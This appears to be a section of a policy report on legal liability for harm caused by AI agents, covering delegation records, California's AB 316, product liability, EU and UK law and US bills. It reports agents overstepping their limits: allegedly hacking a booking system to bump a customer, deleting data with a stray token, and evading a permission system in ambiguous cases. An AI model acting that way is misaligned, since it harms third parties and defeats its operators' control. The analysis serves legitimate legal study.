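The design of a warning greatly affects whether people heed it. In a 2013 study of web browsers, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that users clicked past 70% of Google Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's. Better warnings might therefore still help a company whose staff approve nearly everything.

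Letting software make the decision removes the fatigue, but the user's instructions can still be ambiguous. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Code's automated check did well against plainly dangerous commands. Tallam cites a separate study in which Claude Code's permission system missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. That study used deliberately ambiguous cases, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary work. But disputes about authority mostly arise from ambiguous instructions, and in those cases an automated check's approval is weak evidence that the user had authorised the act.

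A delegation record can also leave out somebody who influenced the agent. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* reports that the law professor Christina Lee calls developers "shadow principals" because they shape what an agent does in ways that agency law does not account for. For example, a developer could configure a shopping agent to prefer shops that pay the developer a commission. The user's signed token would show that she authorised the purchase but not why the agent chose that shop, so an investigator would also need the developer's standing instructions.

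### Stolen keys and anonymous operators

A service can't distinguish someone using a stolen credential from its owner. In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent, and used them to copy data that hundreds of companies stored in Salesforce. The requests appeared to Salesforce's systems to come from an application that those companies had authorised.

Engineers can make stolen tokens less useful. The OIDC-A proposal advises against shared secrets, which work for anyone who copies them, and recommends that agents instead prove they hold a private key without sending it. A thief would then need the key, which a company can store in hardware that makes it hard to copy. Limiting each token's scope also helps, because someone who steals the booking agent's token can get at most one train journey.

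People can also falsely claim that their keys were stolen. The traveller could buy a ticket, regret it and say somebody had taken her phone. Other evidence would usually help settle the matter, such as where the phone was, whether it had required her fingerprint, and who took the train.

Signatures are even less useful against operators who want to stay anonymous. Anyone can create a key in seconds, so signatures from an unknown key prove only that the same keyholder signed each message. MJ Rathbun's operator could have signed everything the agent published without revealing their name. A chain of tokens identifies a person only if it starts with an organisation that checked their identity, such as a bank, an employer or a login provider.

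Websites could refuse agents that lack a chain of delegation records. A payment service has good reason to refuse them, and already has to identify many of its customers. But an open-source project that refused them would lose useful contributions, and the rule would be hard to enforce against an agent that claimed to be human.

### What identification costs in privacy

A delegation record that helps a court also helps anyone else who wants to know what a person has been doing. If the traveller's name appears in every token, the booking agent's company, the payment service and the rail company all learn who she is. An agent that also handles her prescriptions, job applications and donations would leave the same name with each service, and a company that bought or stole the records could combine them.

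Login providers can reduce this by giving each service a different identifier for the same person. OpenID Connect, the standard behind many shared logins, already allows it. The rail company and the pharmacy could not then match their records by identifier alone, but an investigator could ask the provider to connect the records, with a court order if necessary. The traveller has to trust the provider, because it knows every service she uses. The arrangement also fails if the provider deletes its records before anyone asks, or is in a country where the court has no power.

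The amount of identification should depend on what the agent can do. An agent that reads public timetables doesn't need to be linked to anyone, but one that can spend money or delete records should be traceable to a person. Agents that publish are a harder case. If every agent had to carry its operator's name, Scott Shambaugh would have known whom to hold responsible, but an employee who used an agent to send evidence of fraud to a newspaper would be exposed. If agents instead carried an identifier that only a court could connect to a name, Shambaugh would have had a way to find the operator, and the employee would have some protection from her employer.

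## Liability that does not depend on intent, authorisation or foresight

If a court order reveals who ran an agent, the victim has somebody to sue, but she may still lose if she has to prove that this person intended, authorised or should have foreseen the harm. Some liability rules remove one or more of these requirements, and a few require her to prove little more than that the system caused her loss.

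### California's bar on blaming the AI

Of these rules, California's Civil Code section 1714.46, which LASST relies on against OpenAI, helps her least. The legislature passed it as Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), and it bars the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

That defence would have built on an older rule about intervening causes. If an independent force comes between a careless act and the harm, a court may decide that the careless person did not legally cause the harm. An analysis for the California Legislature warned that an AI system's output can appear detached from human control, so defendants might present the system as an intervening cause.

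The section leaves every other defence open. A defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, or show that somebody else was partly at fault. Suppose a customer sues the developer of the online retailer's support agent over the deleted messages. The developer could argue that a server failure would have destroyed them anyway, that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, or that the retailer was careless to give the agent administrator access. It couldn't argue that it isn't liable simply because the agent chose to delete them.

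AB 316 creates no new claim. The customer still has to prove carelessness or a defect, along with causation and loss. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems fair.

### Treating an agent like an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. The victim doesn't have to prove that the employer intended, authorised or foresaw the wrong.

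The rule can cover strange behaviour. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunk seaman returning to his Coast Guard ship in dry dock turned some wheels on the dock's wall, which let in water and caused the ship to slide off its supports. He had no orders to do this and it did not benefit the Coast Guard, but the appeal court held the government liable because the damage arose from a risk that came with keeping a crew there.

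The same reasoning applies fairly well to agents, since the deployer chooses the agent's work, profits from it and can limit the agent's access. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. If a company's human assistant had done this for a client, the company would have had trouble denying responsibility.

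However, vicarious liability normally requires the employee to have committed a wrong, which software can't do. A court would therefore have to ask whether a person who did the same thing would have been liable. That is easy to answer for a break-in but harder for a mistake no person would make. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes a similar comparison within negligence law. Under this proposal, courts would allow claims for financial or emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong, and would adopt a malfunction rule like the one in product liability.

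A court would also have to decide who counts as the agent's employer. The deployer is the natural choice because it assigns the agent's work, but it may be a small firm that would have to pay for a fault in a model it could not inspect. Whether it can recover the money from the developer often depends on a contract the developer wrote. A model bill on product liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would void contracts that shift the liability of the most advanced developers onto other businesses.

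Pearson (2026) would instead shield end users from negligence claims, because AI models are so complex and unpredictable. This makes sense for somebody asking a chatbot about a recipe, but it would be a mistake for a company that gives an agent access to its payment accounts. The company controls how much the agent can spend, and a shield would give it less reason to set a limit.

### Defective products

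In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a piece of wood flew out of a power tool and hit a man in the forehead. California's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is strictly liable for injuries caused by a defective product, so the victim has to prove the defect but not that the manufacturer was careless. Most American states adopted similar rules.

The rule is strictest for manufacturing defects, such as a crack in one bottle that the other bottles don't have. Copies of a model are identical, so people harmed by one will nearly always have to allege a defective design. Most American courts then ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was careless. Foresight therefore matters again, although strict liability was supposed to make it irrelevant. Plaintiffs will usually find it easier to prove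 that the developer should have added a confirmation step than that it should have trained the model differently.

American courts have also often treated software as a service rather than a product, but this is changing. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer go ahead. *AI as a Product* also notes that a system may change after release, so there may be no fixed design to examine.

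Agents often cause purely financial losses, and American courts are reluctant to award damages for such losses under product liability or negligence. Businesses near Los Angeles lost customers after a huge gas leak led thousands of residents to move out. In 2019 California's Supreme Court ruled that the businesses could not recover their lost income in negligence, because the leak had not injured anyone at the businesses or damaged their property.

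### Abnormally dangerous activities

For a few activities, such as blasting, the victim doesn't even have to prove a defect. The rule goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. American courts now generally apply it to activities that are uncommon and carry a high risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

AI agents fit this doctrine poorly because they are in common use and most of the damage they do isn't physical. Reasonable care would also prevent much of it. When a rail car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago, Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because careful handling would have prevented the leak (*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid*, 1990). A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Ryan Calo told Axios that if courts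 see AI as socially useful, they are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable under current law.

A legislature could do so anyway. Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call. The Future of Life Institute has drafted another model bill that would classify frontier AI development as ultra-hazardous, on the grounds that reasonable care can't eliminate the risk and that a few companies get the benefit. According to the institute's summary, the bill covers only catastrophic harm and only the companies that train or control the most advanced models, so it would not help PocketOS or the customer who lost a place in the fitness class.

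Opponents of strict liability argue that it will discourage useful products. A developer receives only part of the benefit its models bring to society, so if it has to pay for all the harm they cause, it may hold back models that would do more good than damage. American makers of small aircraft blamed lawsuits when their output fell from almost 18,000 planes in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Congress then barred most claims over small planes more than 18 years old. Recession and a glut of used planes had also hurt sales, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the lawsuits caused.

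The cost of strict liability depends on how much harm is left after sensible precautions. In the invented example of a coding agent with access to a hosting account, a company that limited the agent's access token and delayed deletions still had a 0.2% yearly chance of losing $20,000. Strict liability for that loss would cost the company an average of $40 a year, so it would have little reason to give up the agent.

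The cost would be much higher for a kind of agent that nobody knows how to make safe, and some companies would stop using it, which may be a good result. Herbosch (2025) observes in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI decisions, like human ones, are imperfect, so wider use inevitably brings some harm. Negligence law gives a careful company no reason to run fewer agents, while strict liability makes it consider whether each use is worth the damage.

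### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) keeps the requirement to prove a defect but makes the proof easier. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive but can come under the new rules if their manufacturer later modifies them substantially.

The new directive makes clear that products include stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems (Pliauskaite, 2024, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*). A hosted agent is therefore a product even though the customer never receives a copy, and its developer counts as the manufacturer. A company that substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control takes on the same liability.

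Only individuals can claim, and they can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. The directive excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. If an agent deletes a family's photographs, the family may have a claim, but a company that loses its customer database does not. Purely financial loss or discrimination is not enough on its own, so a rejected job applicant like Derek Mobley could not use these rules.

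#### Disclosure and presumptions

Claimants still have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, as Chambers' *Defective by Design* explains. Suppose a woman tells an agent to free up space on her computer and it deletes her only copies of the family photographs. The directive helps her in several ways:

- **Evidence:** once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
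- **Defect:** the court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose that evidence. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- **Causation:** if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes, the court presumes that it did.
- **Complexity:** if proof is still excessively difficult, particularly for technical reasons, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

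The developer can rebut all of these presumptions. The last one will help claimants more in some countries than in others. A German judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true, so having to show only that it is likely makes a claimant's task much easier. In Ireland, civil claimants already win if their version is more likely than not, so the presumption may make little difference.

The deletion looks like an obvious malfunction, but the developer could answer that the user asked for large files to be deleted. The court would then have to interpret her instruction, as it would with "clear the backlog by Friday". A product liability claimant can avoid the question of who authorised an act only when the act was plainly outside anything the user could have wanted.

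#### Defects nobody could have discovered

Manufacturers keep a defence for development risks. A developer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant, so it gains nothing by avoiding tests. The relevant period also includes the time the product was under the developer's control, so the developer of a hosted model has to keep up with research after release.

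A German case suggests that the defence will seldom cover harmful behaviour that agents are already known to show. A cracked bottle of mineral water exploded and injured a child. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the defence because the industry knew that reused bottles sometimes exploded, even though it could not have detected the crack in this one. AI developers are in a similar position, since they know that agents sometimes take destructive shortcuts but can't predict when.

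EU countries can remove the defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify this in the public interest. They can also keep older laws that exclude it. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it entirely under the 1985 directive.

Manufacturers also have a defence if the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They lose it if the defect came from software or updates under their control, or from their failure to supply a necessary safety update.

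#### Open weights

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes an open-source model is therefore not liable under it, but a company that builds the model into a product is liable for the model's defects. A business that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services may well be acting commercially, but courts will have to decide.

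Developers who publish model weights object that strict liability is unfair to them because they can't monitor or recall private copies. This is a good argument when a criminal has removed the safeguards, but a much weaker one when the defect existed at release, because the developer could have tested for it.

#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped some of the people these rules exclude. It would have covered fault-based claims, including claims by companies. If the claimant proved the defendant's fault, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that the fault had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. A firm that loses its database to an agent therefore has to rely on its own country's law.

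### Naming a responsible company in advance

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility for a self-driving car before anything goes wrong. The government can authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, takes responsibility for how it drives. This company will normally be the manufacturer or the software developer, and it must be reputable, financially sound and able to keep the vehicle safe.

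While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for the way it drives. Regulators can instead fine the company or withdraw the authorisation, and giving regulators false safety information is a crime. A 2018 statute covers compensation and requires the car's insurer to pay an injured person first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government plans to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

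A similar law for agents would have prevented much of the argument over PocketOS, where decisions by several companies led to the deletion. It would also protect the employee who clicked "approve", just as the Act protects the person in the driver's seat.

General-purpose agents are much harder to authorise than cars. A car performs one task, so the Act can require it to drive as safely as a careful and competent human. An agent may both write software and negotiate a lease, so there is no single human standard for it to meet. Enforcement is also harder, because cars have number plates and the police can stop an unauthorised one, while someone can run a downloaded model at home unnoticed.

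The approach could work for particular powers. A payment service could refuse any agent whose delegation record doesn't name an authorised company, and hospitals could do the same for agents that prescribe drugs. For everything else, the law could make the deployer responsible unless another company has formally accepted responsibility.

### Three bills in Congress

No comparable federal law exists in the United States. Three proposals would make different people liable for different things, and none has passed.

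| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, S. 2937 | Developers, and deployers in limited cases | Physical, financial, reputational and psychological harm from AI products | Introduced in September 2025 and sent to committee |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of agents | Hacking | Announced on 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm their agents do to third parties | Discussion draft published on 7 October 2026 |

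#### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill sponsored by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products. A victim could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. The developer would also be strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, even if it had taken "all possible care".

The bill's definition of a product's design includes unexpected skills and behaviours, which should help people harmed by agents. But claimants who allege a careless design must prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable, and the bill does not define a defect for the strict liability claim. If judges applied the same test to that claim, strict liability would add little.

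A deployer would be liable like a developer only if it substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. It would also be liable in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Otherwise, the court would have to release the deployer from the case on request if the developer was a party and could pay.

This would weaken deployers' reasons to be careful. A retailer that gives a support agent administrator access is using it much as the developer intended, so the retailer would owe nothing under the bill, although ordinary state negligence law might still apply. It would be better to let the victim collect from either company and have the two split the damages according to how careless each was. The EU directive works roughly like this, since a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim.

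#### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley's more recent bill, with Senator Chris Murphy, would amend the federal hacking law, the CFAA. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the two senators have introduced the bill, while Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says that they "announced" it.

A US senator's AI agent liability bill relies on fault, not strict liability. According to a report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. The test for operators involves both knowledge and recklessness.

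Any good coding agent has some ability to hack, so a developer could hardly deny knowing this. Most cases would be about whether the safeguards were reasonable, which is a negligence question. The rival whose price list the sales manager's agent copied could then sue the developer without proving that anybody wanted a break-in.

#### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan's published draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act comes closest to strict liability. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

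The draft is meant for people who never chose to use the agent. A company can negotiate a contract, buy insurance or decide not to use an agent, but the customer who lost a place in the fitness class had none of these options.

#### The case for existing law

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules, and it has started to threaten AI companies. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that on 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told the companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but did not say what would happen if they didn't. Trump has also said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of control.

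There are good arguments for relying on existing law, which is available now and which judges can adapt to each case as the technology changes. Even Ohm, who wants strict liability, praised the common law as flexible. Anat Lior, who examined how well existing doctrines deal with AI in *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), told Axios that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without studying the car's data. Several Republican senators also worry that regulation would let China move ahead.

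But existing law is flexible mainly in deciding what counts as careless. It offers little to someone harmed by an agent when everyone involved was careful, and the CFAA still requires proof of intent. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps remain, especially for model developers. Lior's example is also easy, because everybody knows what a red light means. Courts have no equally clear rule about when an agent may use a password it found in a file.

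### Who would pay for the PocketOS deletion?

Suppose one of the car rental firms sues over the bookings it lost, and each of the following rules applies to the deletion.

| Rule | What the rental firm would have to prove | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|
| AB 316 with California negligence law | Carelessness, and a duty to protect the firm from financial loss | PocketOS, perhaps Railway |
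| Employer-style liability | That a person who did what the agent did would have been careless | PocketOS |
| EU product liability directive | No proof would be enough | Nobody |
| AI LEAD Act | A defect or careless design in the model or the coding tool | Anthropic or Cursor, but only if the claimant is an individual |

AB 316 would stop PocketOS, Cursor and Anthropic from blaming the agent's autonomy. It would not stop Railway, which didn't develop, modify or use the agent, although Railway might still be liable for not having a delay. The rental firm's best claim is against PocketOS, with which it had a contract. The ruling on the gas leak would be a serious obstacle to claims against the other companies.

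Under employer-style liability, PocketOS would have to pay however careful it had been, because a human engineer who used a stray token to delete a volume without checking what was on it would have been careless while doing his job. PocketOS could then try to recover the money from Railway or Cursor under its contracts with them.

The rental firm could not get compensation under the EU directive even if the model and the tool had gone on sale after 9 December, because the firm is a business and the lost data was for work.

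The AI LEAD Act would cover financial injury. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, it would apply to any lawsuit filed after its enactment, even over earlier harm. The bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but the clause creating the right to sue lists only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general. A person who owned a rental business directly could probably sue, but an incorporated company could not. PocketOS would no longer be a defendant as long as the developers could pay.

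Trahan's draft might suit the rental firm best, because the firm is a third party and would not have to prove carelessness. It is less clear whether Anthropic, Cursor or both would count as the developer.

Employer-style liability would be the simplest of these rules for the rental firm, which knew PocketOS and may never have heard of the others. But PocketOS is small, and a few such claims could bankrupt it before it recovered anything from anyone else.

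### When the company can't pay

Insurance normally solves this problem. It pays the victim, and insurers can charge less to companies that limit their agents' access. But many insurers are nervous about covering AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and some large insurers had asked regulators for permission to use broad exclusions of their own.

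AI errors can be harder to insure than house fires because houses seldom all burn at once, while one bad update to a popular model could cause thousands of deletions on the same afternoon. Some specialist insurers sell cover for AI errors, and their prices may become more reliable as claims accumulate. Until then, a law that made insurance compulsory could in effect ban small companies from using agents if they couldn't get cover.

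Even the largest developer might not have enough money to pay for a catastrophe. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 0.1% yearly risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, and could remove the risk for $100 million a year. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, so the precaution is worth its price. But the developer can't lose more than $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million a year. That is less than the precaution costs, so the developer would have no financial reason to buy it, even under strict liability.

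In 2024 Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become disasters, so that developers would pay in advance for risks they could never fully cover. This depends on a smaller accident happening first, and a jury would have to estimate how much worse it could have been.

Another model is the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear accidents. Each reactor operator buys private insurance and, after a serious accident, must contribute to a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together provide about $16 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability. A cap like this gives victims a reliable source of money and keeps insurers in the market, but it also weakens operators' incentive to prevent the worst accidents, so it must be combined with strict safety regulation.

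A compensation fund could also pay victims who have nobody to sue. Even strict liability can't help them, because it needs a defendant. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) compares ordinary liability with two alternatives. One gives companies immunity in return for safety measures, and the other compensates victims quickly without deciding who was at fault. A levy on developers could fund the second scheme, which could then cover harm caused by an agent running on downloaded weights when nobody can find its operator.

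### Payment without blame

Under strict liability, a company that took every precaution owes the same compensation as one that ignored its own engineers. The payment therefore doesn't show that anyone did wrong. If an insurer covers it, a careless manager may not notice any consequence.

Strict liability can also leave the public knowing less. Because the claimant doesn't have to prove what anyone knew, the company has little reason to explain it and may prefer to pay quickly. OpenAI could compensate every organisation whose systems its agents entered and still not reveal what the people who restarted the evaluation on 7 July 2026 believed. A country that adopts strict liability for agents would still need investigators who can demand the company's records.

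Criminal guilt normally requires a guilty mind, but there are a few exceptions with light penalties. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats that inspectors found in one of its warehouses. He had delegated the cleaning, but he had the authority to get the problem fixed. His fine was $250. Legislators could create a similar minor offence for executives who let their AI agents keep breaking into other people's computers.

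The Hawley–Murphy bill may go much further. According to 葉, Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Under the bill, a developer could be guilty because it should have known what its agent could do. A conviction on that basis would show that the company's safeguards were poor, but not that anyone wanted the break-in. A judge deciding between a fine and a prison sentence would still need evidence of intent.
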